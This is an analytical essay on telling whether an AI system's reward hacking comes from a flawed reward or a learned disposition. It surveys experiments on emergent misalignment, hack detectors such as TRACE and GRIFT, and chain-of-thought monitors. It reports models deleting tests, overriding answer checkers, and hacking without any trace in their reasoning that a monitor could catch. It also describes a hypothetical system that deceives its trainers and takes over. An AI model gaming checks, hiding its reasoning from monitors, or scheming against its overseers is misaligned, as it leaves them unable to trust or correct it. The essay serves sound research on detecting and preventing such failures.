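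Suppose the investigator settles on R₁, blames the reward, and then runs a retraining test, replacing R₁ with R₂ and retraining from the same starting point on the same locked tasks. Every possible episode earns the same reward under R₂ as under R₁, so the new model will delete tests as often as the old one did, apart from chance differences between runs. The retraining test therefore appears to implicate the disposition, even though the shift test implicated the reward.

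The investigator could get a different result by unlocking the folders during retraining, because the model would then sometimes delete tests and earn nothing for it under R₂. But this changes the training situations as well as the reward, so a success would not show which change mattered.

A strong objection to asking about hypothetical rewards at all is that a reward the model never received can't have shaped it. If replacing R₁ with R₂ would have left the training unchanged, the choice between them played no part in causing the failure. *Outer vs inner misalignment* makes much the same point when it moves from classifying behaviour to looking for causes.

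The objection is right about past training, but the hypothetical reward still matters if training continues. Suppose the developers keep training the assistant in open folders, where its honest attempts pass 70 percent of the time. In Barzdukas and colleagues' simplified model of training, a habit grows or shrinks in proportion to how much more or less reward it earns on average than the alternative. Under R₁, always deleting the failed tests earns 0.3 points more than relying on honest attempts, so the habit spreads. Under R₂, a policy that deletes tests instead of solving the problem earns 0.7 points less, so it dies out.

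Ngo expects very capable systems to keep learning after release, and considers two possibilities. If a system's goals change easily, developers who notice misbehaviour can quickly train it away, and the rewards they choose at that stage mostly determine what happens next. If its goals are robust, even many penalties may not change them. An assistant penalised for deleting tests might learn only that people check for missing tests. Ngo treats these cases as ends of a spectrum and doesn't give a number of training steps that would separate them.

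An investigator should therefore say which extension of the reward a verdict relies on, and treat the verdict as a forecast of what more training would do. Only the rewards the model received are relevant to explaining the failure that has already happened.

### Which training cues does the test include?

The investigator also has to choose the new situation, and that choice can determine the result. For some experiments in *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026), the researchers mixed the insecure programs with harmless chat responses instead of training on one after the other. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", with and without the prompt about Python strings. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

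| Model and share of insecure code in training | Questions alone | With the Python prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20 percent | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o, 90 percent | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1, 20 percent | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1, 90 percent | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

Even a model trained on 90 percent insecure code looks nearly harmless when asked the questions alone, but it is broadly misaligned when the prompt also asks for a particular format. An investigator who used only the questions could reasonably conclude that the bad examples had not affected its behaviour outside programming.

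The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Someone who has seen the training data can easily guess these cues, but not other cues. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of examples that gave it the persona of Adolf Hitler whenever a question included a certain formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the trained models said they were Hitler 31 percent of the time when tested with that instruction. The researchers then repeated the training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten models identified as Hitler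 at most 1 percent of the time when tested without the prompt. Restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100 percent. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also raised it, but by less. A second inoculation prompt worked much better, and only prompts very similar to it brought the persona back.

The results also weaken Ngo's rule of thumb that failures in situations similar to training usually come from the reward. The Python prompt makes a question more like the insecure-code training, but that training never included dangerous advice or praise for extremists, so the model must still have produced these by generalizing from the examples it saw.

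*Countdown-Code* (2026) gives an example of a failure that nearly disappears when a cue is removed. Its models solved arithmetic puzzles, and an inoculation prompt told them that they could override the function that checked their answers. By the end, they did so nearly 100 percent of the time. When the researchers tested the models without that statement, the cheating almost stopped in both models tested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

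The paper takes this as evidence that the cheating depended on the prompt and was not "deeply internalized". That conclusion is fair only for the prompts the paper compared. Testing with the cue shows whether the failure is still there, and testing without it shows whether the failure has spread beyond the cue. Both tests need a control model without the flawed training, since a prompt alone can change a model's answers.

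It is unclear how strong these effects are in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Conditional misalignment* used small-scale fine-tuning on ready-made examples, and conditions closer to reinforcement learning weakened the effect. In one such experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. Restoring the exact prompt made 21.6 percent of its answers to the open-ended questions misaligned when it had trained on another model's answers, but only 11.6 percent when it had trained on its own. Milder versions of the prompt had no effect after it trained on its own answers. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training examples lowered the misalignment rate from 6.3 to 3.1 percent. But MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning and still found misalignment that depended on the type of task.

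### Ways the two tests can conflict

*My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* says that the usual categories can't properly describe a failure with several weak points. Many of the conflicts below involve such failures, but some arise only because a repair was incomplete or a test left out the relevant cue.

| Retraining test | Distribution-shift test | Likely reasons |
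|---|---|---|
| Fresh retraining removes the failure, which points to the reward | The behaviour would have scored badly in the new situation, which points to goal misgeneralization | The reward created a disposition that then spread, or the repair also changed the training situations |
| The failure survives fresh retraining, which points to the disposition | The behaviour would have scored well in the new situation, which points to the reward | The repaired reward has a new flaw, the old and new rewards agree on every training task, or a starting tendency can produce the failure alone |
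| The failure survives filtered retraining, which points to the disposition | The behaviour would have scored well in the new situation, which points to the reward | The remaining episodes still reward something closely related, such as overwriting a test while also solving the problem |
| Onward retraining removes the failure from the tasks it covers | The failure returns in situations with cues from the original training | The later training suppressed the habit in some situations and left it in place in others |
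| The failure survives onward retraining when the investigator tests it on tasks like the original ones | The model behaves well in the new situation | The habit depends on a cue that the new situation lacks |

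## How far can a model's reasoning and internal states settle the matter?

When a retraining test points to the reward and a distribution-shift test points to the disposition, an investigator can try to settle the question by looking inside the model. Researchers have become fairly good at detecting cheating this way. Working out how the model came to cheat is much harder from the same evidence, and a flawed reward can make some of that evidence unreliable.

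### What each kind of evidence measures

The easiest evidence to read is the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. Developers often use a second language model, called a *monitor*, to read it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes questions about influence (why a model gave an answer) from those about process (what steps it took). Written reasoning can be good evidence of the steps but poor evidence of why the model gave its answer. For example, the models that learned to choose A often did the arithmetic correctly but didn't use the result. A model's stated beliefs can also mislead. The models in *Shallow Beliefs* expressed approval of hacking but did not generalize as that approval would suggest.

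An *activation probe*, like the one Wong and colleagues used to filter out cheating, learns from examples labelled as, say, honest or hacking. It tests whether the activations contain information that separates the two groups, but the model's behavior may not depend on that information.

A response's gradient describes how each of the model's parameters would have to change to make that response more likely. If two responses have similar gradients, training on either would push the model in a similar direction. Gradients are only indirect evidence of how the model arrived at a response, because they describe how it would learn to repeat that response.

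### How early can the model earn the reward?

A model that finds the answer leaked in the question doesn't need to reason its way to it. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, built a detector called TRACE on this idea. It cuts a model's reasoning short at various points and forces the model to answer immediately. For mathematics problems, the researchers sampled five answers at each cut and recorded what share earned the reward. If R(p) is the expected reward after a fraction p of the reasoning, the score is the area under the curve:

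TRACE score = ∫₀¹ R(p) dp

A cheating model that earns the reward 90 percent of the time, no matter where its reasoning is cut off, would score 0.9. An honest model whose chance of earning it rises steadily from 10 to 90 percent as it reasons would score 0.5. TRACE flags a response if its score is above the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

To test this, the researchers trained models on mathematics problems with one of two loopholes. Either the prompt contained the right answer disguised as a problem number, or the grader accepted any negative number. They identified the real hacks by removing the loophole's advantage, for example by replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one and checking whether the model then failed.

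The written reasoning often showed no obvious sign that the model was exploiting a loophole. On a question about triangles formed by the corners of a cube, one model worked towards a wrong result, appeared to correct itself and ended with the leaked answer. When forced to answer early, it could already give the leaked answer. Models that exploited the other loophole sometimes solved the problem in the normal way and then put a minus sign in front of the result.

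A detector's F1 score is high only if it catches most hacks and raises few false alarms. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on leaked mathematics answers, TRACE's F1 score came close to the maximum of 1, while a 72-billion-parameter monitor levelled off near 0.7. On programming problems, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor stayed below 0.1, even though the prompt told the model being monitored to admit to using the leaked solution.

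TRACE works by cutting a model's reasoning short, so it can't be used on a model that writes none. One small model learned to skip its reasoning altogether, which left the monitor with nothing to examine either. A model can also get a high TRACE score without cheating, because it may write several paragraphs about an easy problem when it knew the answer from the start.

### Gradient fingerprints

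Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, developed a method called GRIFT that compares the gradients of different responses. For a prompt x and a response y made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, they start from the usual training loss:

L = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The method adds a small number of trainable parameters to the five layers whose activations differ most from the previous layer's. A response's *fingerprint* is the gradient of L with respect to these parameters, compressed into a shorter vector of fixed length. An algorithm sorts the fingerprints into two groups. A reviewer, which in the experiments was a strong language model, then inspects the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group to decide which group contains the hacks.

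Let d⁺ be a fingerprint's squared distance from the centre of the honest group, and d⁻ its squared distance from the centre of the hacking group. The score is:

S = exp(−d⁻) / [exp(−d⁺) + exp(−d⁻)]

It is 0.5 for a response midway between the groups and higher for one nearer the hacks. On multiple-choice logic questions, GRIFT's F1 score was about 0.8, compared with 0.6 for TRACE and 0.4 for a reasoning monitor. On programming problems, the scores were about 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. GRIFT was especially useful early in training on mathematics, when hacking had begun but was not yet dominant. It worked less well once more than 90 percent of responses were hacks, because the algorithm tends to form groups of similar size.

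The comparison slightly favours GRIFT, since it was the only method for which someone inspected examples. But on mathematics, at most of the training steps the researchers checked, GRIFT also beat a classifier they had trained on labelled activations from the same layers. Simple text features, such as length, did not separate the hacks from the honest responses.

The researchers also used GRIFT to choose training examples for a model that had partly learned to copy leaked mathematics answers. This raised the model's accuracy when the leak was absent from 30.5 to 37.1 percent, while choosing correct answers at random raised it to 32.0 percent. A model trained without leaks reached 48.4 percent. A detector such as GRIFT can therefore help to reduce a failure without showing what caused it.

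### Why detecting a hack does not locate its cause

Two models can both copy leaked answers for different reasons. One learned to do it because its training problems contained leaks and copying them earned reward. The other already had the habit, and its later rewards were sound. Given a new problem with a leaked answer, both can answer before doing any reasoning, so TRACE should give both a high score. If a detector catches 90 percent of hacks regardless of how the habit arose, a positive result doesn't change the odds between the two explanations.

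TRACE's threshold is also a problem because it relies on the model not having hacked before reinforcement learning. If a model's average score rises from 0.3 to 0.7 during training, TRACE flags the trained model's typical response. If the model had started at 0.7 because it was already copying leaked answers, TRACE would miss the same behaviour. TRACE is therefore least sensitive when the hacking comes from a tendency the model had before training. Wang, Joshi and colleagues recognize this weakness and suggest setting the threshold on a small set of examples believed to have no loopholes. That could make TRACE more sensitive, but it still wouldn't show where the hacking came from.

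These methods also can't tell a flawed reward from a confounded training set. In GRIFT's tests on the logic questions, a right answer with bad reasoning counted as a hack, because the model could have guessed it from a handful of options. People could accept all of GRIFT's results and still disagree about whether rewarding such an answer is a flaw in the reward. A model trained on questions whose answer was always A would probably also get a high TRACE score on those questions, since it could earn full reward before writing any reasoning, even though every reward it received was correct.

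The disposition can be just as misleading when it is visible. In OpenAI's experiments on emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues trained a version of o3-mini with a grader that rewarded insecure code. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes took on a "bad boy persona". This persona appeared after training under the flawed reward, and models rewarded for correct advice mentioned such personas much less often. An investigator who saw only the reasoning would probably blame the model's disposition and overlook the flawed reward.

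The same researchers may have found the internal counterpart of these personas. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into *features*, many of which people can interpret. One feature in GPT-4o, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on text such as quotations from morally dubious characters. It became more active in every broadly misaligned model they examined.

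They suggest that the model learned such personas from its original training text and that later training on bad answers strengthened them, because a nasty character is more likely to give bad answers. If so, the feature reflects both the starting tendency and the faulty training signal, so finding it in a failed model is no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues got closer to a cause in one case by sorting responses into two groups by TRACE score and asking a language model to compare them. It correctly identified the disguised problem number as the loophole. A developer then knows which part of the training environment to fix, but still doesn't know whether the model already tended to look for such shortcuts before training there.

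### How a flawed reward can spoil the evidence

The internal evidence so far has been ambiguous but available. However, Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found that models trained under a flawed reward often hacked without any sign of it in their reasoning. They started with three language models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and trained two copies of each, one with a reward that matched the instructions and one with a reward that favoured something else. The table gives the range of hacking rates across the three models, in percent.

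| Task in the prompt | What the flawed reward favoured | Hacking after sound reward | Hacking after flawed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Going over the limit | 0 | 100 |
| Score two responses that people liked equally | Preferring the response by Google's Gemini to the one by Anthropic's Claude | 0 | 93–100 |
| Write a program that passes every test | Passing at least one test and failing at least one | 11–15 | 59–67 |

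A monitor then read the task and the model's reasoning, but not its final output, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task. It caught only 18 percent of the hacks. On the first task, the models reasoned mainly about staying within the length limit and then wrote answers up to three times too long. On the programming task, the reasoning in some runs shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger monitor did better only where the reasoning contained a clue, such as a draft of the program.

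Yan and Hewitt tested whether the models avoided mentioning the hack because the prompt forbade it. They removed the word limit from the prompt and trained the models again, but the monitor did no better on average. Two of the models became harder to monitor, and the third became easier because it listed many topics to cover, which suggested a long answer.

The word "degrades" in the paper's title is a little strong. The reasoning that shrank to a few words clearly became less useful, but the main result is that monitoring scores stayed low as hacking increased, not that the models first hacked openly and then learned to hide it.

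How do Yan and Hewitt know that the reward was responsible? They compare the two copies of each model. If h₁ is the hacking rate after training on the flawed reward and h₀ the rate after training on the sound one, the share of hacks they attribute to the flaw is:

(h₁ − h₀) / h₁

For the smallest model on the programming task, this is (0.67 − 0.15) / 0.67, or about 78 percent. The calculation doesn't use the model's reasoning. It also doesn't rule out a joint cause, because the experiment did not vary the models' starting tendencies, and some of those hacks may have depended on both a starting tendency and the flawed reward.

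These results make it risky to treat the absence of suspicious reasoning as evidence that the reward was sound. In this experiment, the monitor missed 82 percent of hacks by models trained on a flawed reward. Even if it missed every failure with any other cause, finding nothing in one transcript would only multiply the odds of a flawed reward by 0.82, a reduction of less than a fifth. That transcript would therefore be weak evidence for a misgeneralized goal.

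The result may not carry over to every model. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce how much monitors could learn from a model's reasoning, even at the largest scale then in use. Yan and Hewitt point out that earlier studies usually induced a hack by planting a cue in the prompt. A model often mentions such a cue, so the monitor only has to match it to the prompt. When the hack comes from training, the prompt contains nothing to match. But Yan and Hewitt rewarded the wrong behaviour far more consistently than most real training would.

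They also tested a remedy that doesn't require anyone to know the flaw in advance. A language model looked at outputs from throughout training, along with their scores, and proposed eight descriptions of what the reward favoured. The researchers kept the description that most increased an untrained model's reward when added to the prompt. They then repeated the training, adding this description to half the prompts when generating responses but leaving it out when updating the model on those responses. After this training, the monitor caught 85 percent of hacks, and the models wrote things like "We need to produce buggy solution".

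This improves monitoring, but the new reasoning is not independent evidence about the cause, because the researchers had already inferred the flaw from outputs and scores and then trained the model to write about it. The description of the flaw is the useful part for diagnosis. One description for the judging task was that the reward favoured Gemini's response "regardless of response quality", which is enough to expose the fault without anyone reading the model's reasoning.

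### Is written reasoning becoming less informative?

Recent tests suggest that written reasoning will become less reliable evidence regardless of the reward. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines *monitorability* in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that support monitorability are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

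Models can now do more without writing anything down. The Chinese news site Ifeng described AISI's tests in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested before it solved only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

This also matters for TRACE, because a model that can legitimately solve a hard problem without written reasoning will earn the reward however early its reasoning is cut off, just as a cheating model does. As models improve, a high TRACE score will be weaker evidence of hacking unless the problems also get harder.

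In AISI's tests, according to Ifeng, recent models are also better than earlier ones at leaving things out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, though they still struggle when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated models' inability to do this as a safeguard. AISI has no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

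*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, traces the two changes to different stages of development. Better prediction of text after the original training, and some changes in architecture, make models more capable without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. An investigator therefore can't assume that a flawed reward caused uninformative reasoning.

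Further training may reverse some of the loss. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a model's reasoning for being informative about its output. This stage helped three models whose reasoning had become less useful, for example because developers had trained them to shorten it or to satisfy a monitor. But even if the reasoning becomes better at predicting an output, it may not explain how the model acquired the habit behind that output.

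### Changing a feature and following it through training

The detectors described above all rely on patterns that accompany hacking. Showing that an internal feature helps to *cause* a failure requires changing the feature and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Wang and colleagues did this with the toxic persona. They searched about 2.1 million features in GPT-4o for those that became more active after training on bad examples, and picked 1,000 candidates. They then *steered* the model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model ran.

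Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, which shows that the feature can produce the behaviour. However, strong enough steering might create behaviour that the model normally produces by some other route. Weakening the feature in models that were already misaligned reduced the misalignment, which shows that those models depended on it at least partly. The researchers limited the strength of the steering so that no more than 10 percent of answers became incoherent, since a model can also stop misbehaving because it has stopped making sense.

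Weakening one feature may have no visible effect, for the same reason that repairing one of two redundant causes may not. Wang and colleagues found ten features that strongly affected misalignment, several of them related to sarcasm. If one feature can produce the same effect as another, an experimenter may have to weaken both to see a change.

The same kind of experiment works on written reasoning. Yan and Hewitt took reasoning from models trained on the flawed rewards and had the original model, which had never learned to hack, continue from it. On the word-limit task, reasoning that listed many topics led this model to hack almost as often as reasoning that stated the flawed reward. The reasoning could therefore lead a model to hack without revealing the hack to a monitor.

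Steering shows what a trained model's behaviour depends on now. To learn how it got that way, an investigator also has to measure the feature before the rewarded stage and at checkpoints during it, and do the same for a copy trained under a sound reward. If steering has confirmed that the feature drives the failure, the measurements would suggest the following:

| Feature before the rewarded stage | Under the flawed reward | Under the sound reward | Likely explanation |
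|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Becomes active | Stays inactive | The flawed reward brought the disposition about |
| Weak | Grows stronger | Stays weak | The flawed reward amplified a starting tendency |
| Strong | Stays strong | Stays strong | The disposition was there before |
| Weak or inactive | Grows stronger | Grows just as much | Something else in the training is responsible, such as its choice of tasks |

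TRACE offers a partial example. It tracked one model trained with leaked answers and another trained without them. The score rose sharply in the first model when it began to hack and stayed flat in the second. The comparison is good evidence that the leaks mattered, because a rise in the first model alone could have had other causes. But TRACE did not alter anything inside the models.

Wang and colleagues did alter the models, but their most suggestive evidence about training comes from comparing models trained separately on different proportions of bad examples, rather than checkpoints from one run. When 5 percent of the examples were bad, the toxic persona was already substantially more active, although the models still scored zero on the misalignment tests. Visible misalignment appeared only at 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. Internal measurements can therefore reveal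 the effect of a faulty training signal before it shows in behaviour.

A feature that is inactive at the start of training is weaker evidence, because the model might already have a tendency that doesn't show up in any single feature. In *Shallow Beliefs*, the documents that linked hacking with consequentialism had little visible effect until the model learned to hack. An investigator would have to repeat the training from a different starting model to find out whether the feature's growth depends on such a tendency.

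Wang and colleagues also had an unusually easy case, because they knew what misbehaviour to look for, could reproduce it readily, and compared models before and after a short period of training. Over a long training run, a model's internal representations may change so much that a feature found at the start means something different by the end. The researchers suggest that other tools may be necessary in that case.

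## Does it make sense to name a single cause?

In *Pop quiz* (2023), Rohin Shah describes a hypothetical failure and asks whether it is outer misalignment (a failure of the reward) or inner misalignment (a failure of what the system learned). An AI system writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Programmers check each request, and if it is useful, they merge it and reward the system. During training, they always judge correctly. After its release, the system builds farms where people have to spend all day merging requests that add only useless print statements.

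Shah also wrote a longer version, in which the system noticed that it was in training and wrote useful requests to trick the programmers while already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

More than ten full-time alignment researchers took the quiz. Most classified the short version as outer misalignment, and almost all classified the long version as inner misalignment. The long version only adds information to the short one, so if the added detail makes the failure clearly inner, anyone without that detail should have answered "inner" or "ambiguous".

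The poll was informal, and respondents changed their minds quickly once they discussed it. Some may have been consistent, if the short version made a faulty reward seem much more likely, and one reader of the post reported thinking roughly this. Shah doubts that this explains the pattern and suggests that people respond to the wording, thinking of the reward when they read about the training process and of the model when they read about its thinking. But most failures involve both, because a training process produced the model and the model's thinking then led to the harm. An investigator who finds scheming in a model's written reasoning could easily switch from blaming the reward to blaming the model's disposition without having learned anything new about the reward.

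### Three ways to sort failures

Shah considers three rules for classifying failures and rejects them all. One rule calls a failure outer misalignment if the objective that the designers built into training differs from what they wanted, and inner misalignment if the system's behaviour reveals an objective different from the one they built in. For the pull-request system, the result depends on how we describe the objective its designers built in. If it was "how well the request implements the feature, in a programmer's judgement", the farms are an inner failure. If it was "how likely a programmer is to merge the request", they are an outer failure, since a captive programmer merges everything. The training record fits both descriptions, as it did for the assistant that deleted tests.

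Another rule classifies a failure only by the feedback the system actually received. Bad feedback means outer misalignment, and good feedback followed by bad generalization means inner misalignment. This avoids hypothetical rewards, but someone still has to define bad feedback. The programmers rewarded only useful requests, so if good feedback means rewarding the right action, the failure is inner. If it means rewarding the right action done for the right reasons, the programmers gave bad feedback every time they rewarded a request that the system wrote to deceive them, and the failure is outer. The rule is even harder to apply when some feedback was good and some was bad. Shah asks how many pieces of bad feedback it takes before a failure counts as outer, and there is no obvious number.

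The remaining rule is to look for the root cause. Shah finds this intuitively better but hard to make precise, because a failure often has more than one root cause.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, defended the distinction in a comment on the post, but only for rewards that depend on behaviour alone. Under such a reward, an investigator can look for a moment in training when the system was rewarded for doing something its programmers didn't want. Neither version of the quiz contains such a moment, so Byrnes classifies both as inner misalignment. He agrees that the two terms stop being meaningful if the reward also depends on what the system is thinking. He thinks developers should be looking at rewards of that kind, because he expects training on behaviour alone to go badly.

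Byrnes's rule gives a clear answer for the quiz and for the models that learned to choose A. It doesn't help with a failure like OpenAI's goblins, where the reward favoured the unwanted habit in some conversations and the model then carried it into others. An investigator can identify where the habit was rewarded, but those rewards explain only part of the failure.

Even everyday terms can imply a cause that nobody has established. In 2025 Byrnes, in *steve2152's Shortform*, questioned why people call o3's lying and cheating "reward hacking", if that means earning a high reward in training by a strategy nobody wanted. A reply in the thread pointed out that people often use the term for any unwanted behaviour that scores well on some evaluation, whether or not training rewarded it. This looser use doesn't imply a cause, but a reader who takes the term strictly will think that someone has traced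 the cheating to the reward.

### Sorting failures or planning to avoid them

Shah concludes that nobody needs to sort failures in this way, but that the distinction is useful for planning. A team can decide what good feedback would be, find a way to provide it, and then make sure that the system generalizes well from it. Providing good feedback roughly corresponds to outer alignment, and generalizing well to inner alignment. The team can divide its work this way without believing that every failure belongs to one half of the plan.

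Alex Turner, one of the researchers behind the prompt-swapping experiment, doubts that it makes a good plan either. In the strategy Turner criticizes, as CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023) summarizes it, developers capture what they want very precisely in a loss function (a score that training tries to lower), train the AI on it, and get the AI to care only about optimizing it. Turner argues that each step involves either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. In the original essay, Turner compares the loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the finished statue. On this view, a reward should be judged by its effect on the model, and differing from the designers' goal doesn't by itself make it flawed.

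*My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* lists every weak point. In one hide-and-seek game, the hiding team exploited a glitch to get rid of a ramp that the seekers needed. People usually blame the reward, but the post recommends naming the game's faulty physics as well. A commenter objected that such a list doesn't help anyone plan, because it doesn't divide the problem into parts whose solutions would together solve the whole. That is a fair objection to using the list for planning, but the list can still describe what went wrong.

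### How much would the rewards have to change?

Ngo's version of the root-cause rule, in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, is the most promising attempt to keep the distinction for failures with mixed causes, because it replaces a yes-or-no question with a measurement. The smaller the change to the training rewards that would have prevented the failure, the more the reward was at fault. Ngo suggests that researchers might measure this by tracing a model's outputs back to particular training examples.

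The coding assistant learns to quit early only if it has both a faulty grader and an inclination to look for ways around checks. If it quits early in 20 of its first 1,000 attempts, and withholding the reward from those 20 would have stopped the habit before it spread, the correction is small, so by Ngo's measure the reward was at fault.

Suppose the starting tendency came from a single sentence in the training prompt that told the assistant to pass the tests by any means. Deleting that sentence would also have prevented the failure, so by the same standard the tendency was at fault. One sentence and 20 rewards can't be compared in size because they share no common unit. Ngo's measure points to the reward here only because it leaves out changes to anything else.

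The measure errs in the opposite direction when either cause alone would produce the failure. Suppose a model learned from promotional writing to praise weak business plans, but would otherwise have learned this from its raters' marks. If no change to the marks would have prevented the failure, Ngo's measure attributes none of it to the reward.

The diagnosis can also change as technology improves. Ngo notes that current rewards depend only on what a model does. If researchers learn to reward or penalize its activations as well, they could prevent more failures by changing the reward, and those failures would then count as outer misalignment. Ngo welcomes this, because turning an inner failure into a more legible outer one is a step towards fixing it. That makes sense if the purpose is to find something developers can fix, but a failure now blamed on the model could be blamed on the reward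 a decade later, even though the failure itself hadn't changed.

### Forces on a particle and genes in a plant

Philosophers and biologists have argued for decades about how to divide an effect among its causes. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 1994) starts with a case where the division works. Suppose gravity alone would accelerate a particle at 3 metres per second squared, electricity alone would accelerate it at 2 in the same direction, and the two together accelerate it at 5.

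Sober distinguishes how much a cause *contributed* to an effect from how much *difference* it made. For the particle, the two questions have the same answer. Gravity contributed 3, and without gravity the acceleration would have been lower by 3. The answers match because the joint effect is the sum of what each force would have done alone.

Genes and environment do not combine like this. A plant needs both to grow at all, so taking away its genes, its water or its light would remove its entire height.

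A flawed reward and a bad starting tendency can combine like the forces, like the genes and environment, or somewhere in between. In the first invented four-cell table, the model failed on 0.40 of tasks with both faults, 0.10 with only the flawed reward, 0.05 with only the bad tendency and 0.01 with neither. Adding the flawed reward alone raises the failure rate by 0.09, but removing it from the model with both faults lowers the rate by 0.35. These two numbers would be equal if the faults combined like forces on a particle, but here they differ by 0.26, which is the interaction.

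A cause can contribute a lot to an outcome without making a difference to whether it happens. An arsonist's match may have supplied the heat that burned down a forest, even if lightning was about to burn it down anyway. Similarly, if a failure persists after retraining with a different reward, this shows that the old reward made little difference, given everything else, but it may still have helped produce the original failure.

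### What shares of variance can and can't show

Lewontin (2006, reprinted from 1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, illustrates the point with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks is a fair way to measure their contributions. But if one man only makes mortar for the other to build with, nobody can sensibly work out who did more by comparing quantities of mortar and brick.

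Lewontin distinguishes this from deciding between causes that exclude each other. A doctor can ask whether a disorder comes from one rare gene or from many common genes interacting with the environment. An investigator can ask whether a model came from the training run with the loophole open or the one with it closed. Both questions have a right answer. Lewontin blames much of the old quarrel over nature and nurture on people who treated two interacting causes as alternatives.

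Scientists can't say how much of one plant's height comes from its genes, so they often measure how much of the variation in height across a population is associated with genetic differences instead. Lewontin objects that this answers a different question, and that the answer depends on which genes and environments are in the population.

The invented table shows how badly this can mislead. Imagine two surveys of a large number of models, all with exactly the failure rates in the table. Half the models in each survey have the bad tendency, and it is equally common under both rewards. The surveys differ only in how many models had a flawed reward:

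| Share of models with a flawed reward | Variance due to reward | Variance due to tendency | Variance due to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| 95 percent | 10% | 87% | 3% |

Models with a flawed reward fail 22 percentage points more often on average in both surveys. If a share p of the models have one, the variance due to the reward is:

p · (1 − p) · 0.22²

This shrinks as p approaches 1, because rewards vary less and so explain less. An analyst who saw only the 95 percent survey would probably recommend working on the starting tendency. But repairing every tendency in that survey would lower the average failure rate from 23.9 percent to about 9.6 percent, while repairing every reward would lower it to 3 percent.

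Lewontin warns against this inference. Even if a trait has a heritability of 1, meaning genetic differences account for all of its variation, a simple change in the environment can transform it. Eliminating a source of variation can even increase the total variation. In the 50 percent survey, for example, giving every model the bad tendency would raise the variance in failure rates by 30 percent.

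Lewontin allows one exception, when the effects of genes and environment simply add. The difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment, so an estimate from one population also holds in others. He complains that researchers often assume additivity without evidence.

### Compared with what?

Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, extends Lewontin's criticism but disagrees with the usual conclusion that nobody can apportion causes in an individual case. Northcott defines the strength of a cause C as:

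E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

Here E is the size of the effect, C₁ is the actual level of the cause, C₀ is the level chosen for comparison, and W is everything else, which has to stay the same. A cause's strength is therefore defined only relative to the comparison level and the background conditions.

In Northcott's invented example, a farmer can improve a crop's fertilizer or its breed. A small improvement in fertilizer adds 3 units to the plants' average height and a large one adds 7.5, while small and large improvements in breed add 2.5 and 5. Fertilizer is the stronger cause if the same money buys either a large improvement in fertilizer or a small one in breed, but breed is stronger if the money buys either a small improvement in fertilizer or a large one in breed. Analysis of variance ranks fertilizer first by a huge margin in both cases.

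This explains why people find it absurd to divide a plant's height between genes and environment. They are comparing the plant with one that has no genes or no environment, and on that comparison each cause accounts for the full height. Comparing it with a plant of another breed, or one grown with cheaper fertilizer, gives a sensible answer.

Similarly, "the reward caused this" could mean that the failure would not have occurred with the loophole patched, with human graders, or without any reinforcement learning. This is why hacking training in *Shallow Beliefs* had a smaller effect on the document-trained model when measured against a copy trained in the patched environment than against the same model before reinforcement learning, although both measurements are correct.

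Some disputes over causes therefore involve less disagreement than they seem to. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, attributes the conflict between Lewontin and the philosopher Neven Sesardic over heritability to different concepts of genetic causation, as well as different motives and contexts. Two investigators who disagree about whether a reward caused a failure should first check that they are comparing the model with the same alternative.

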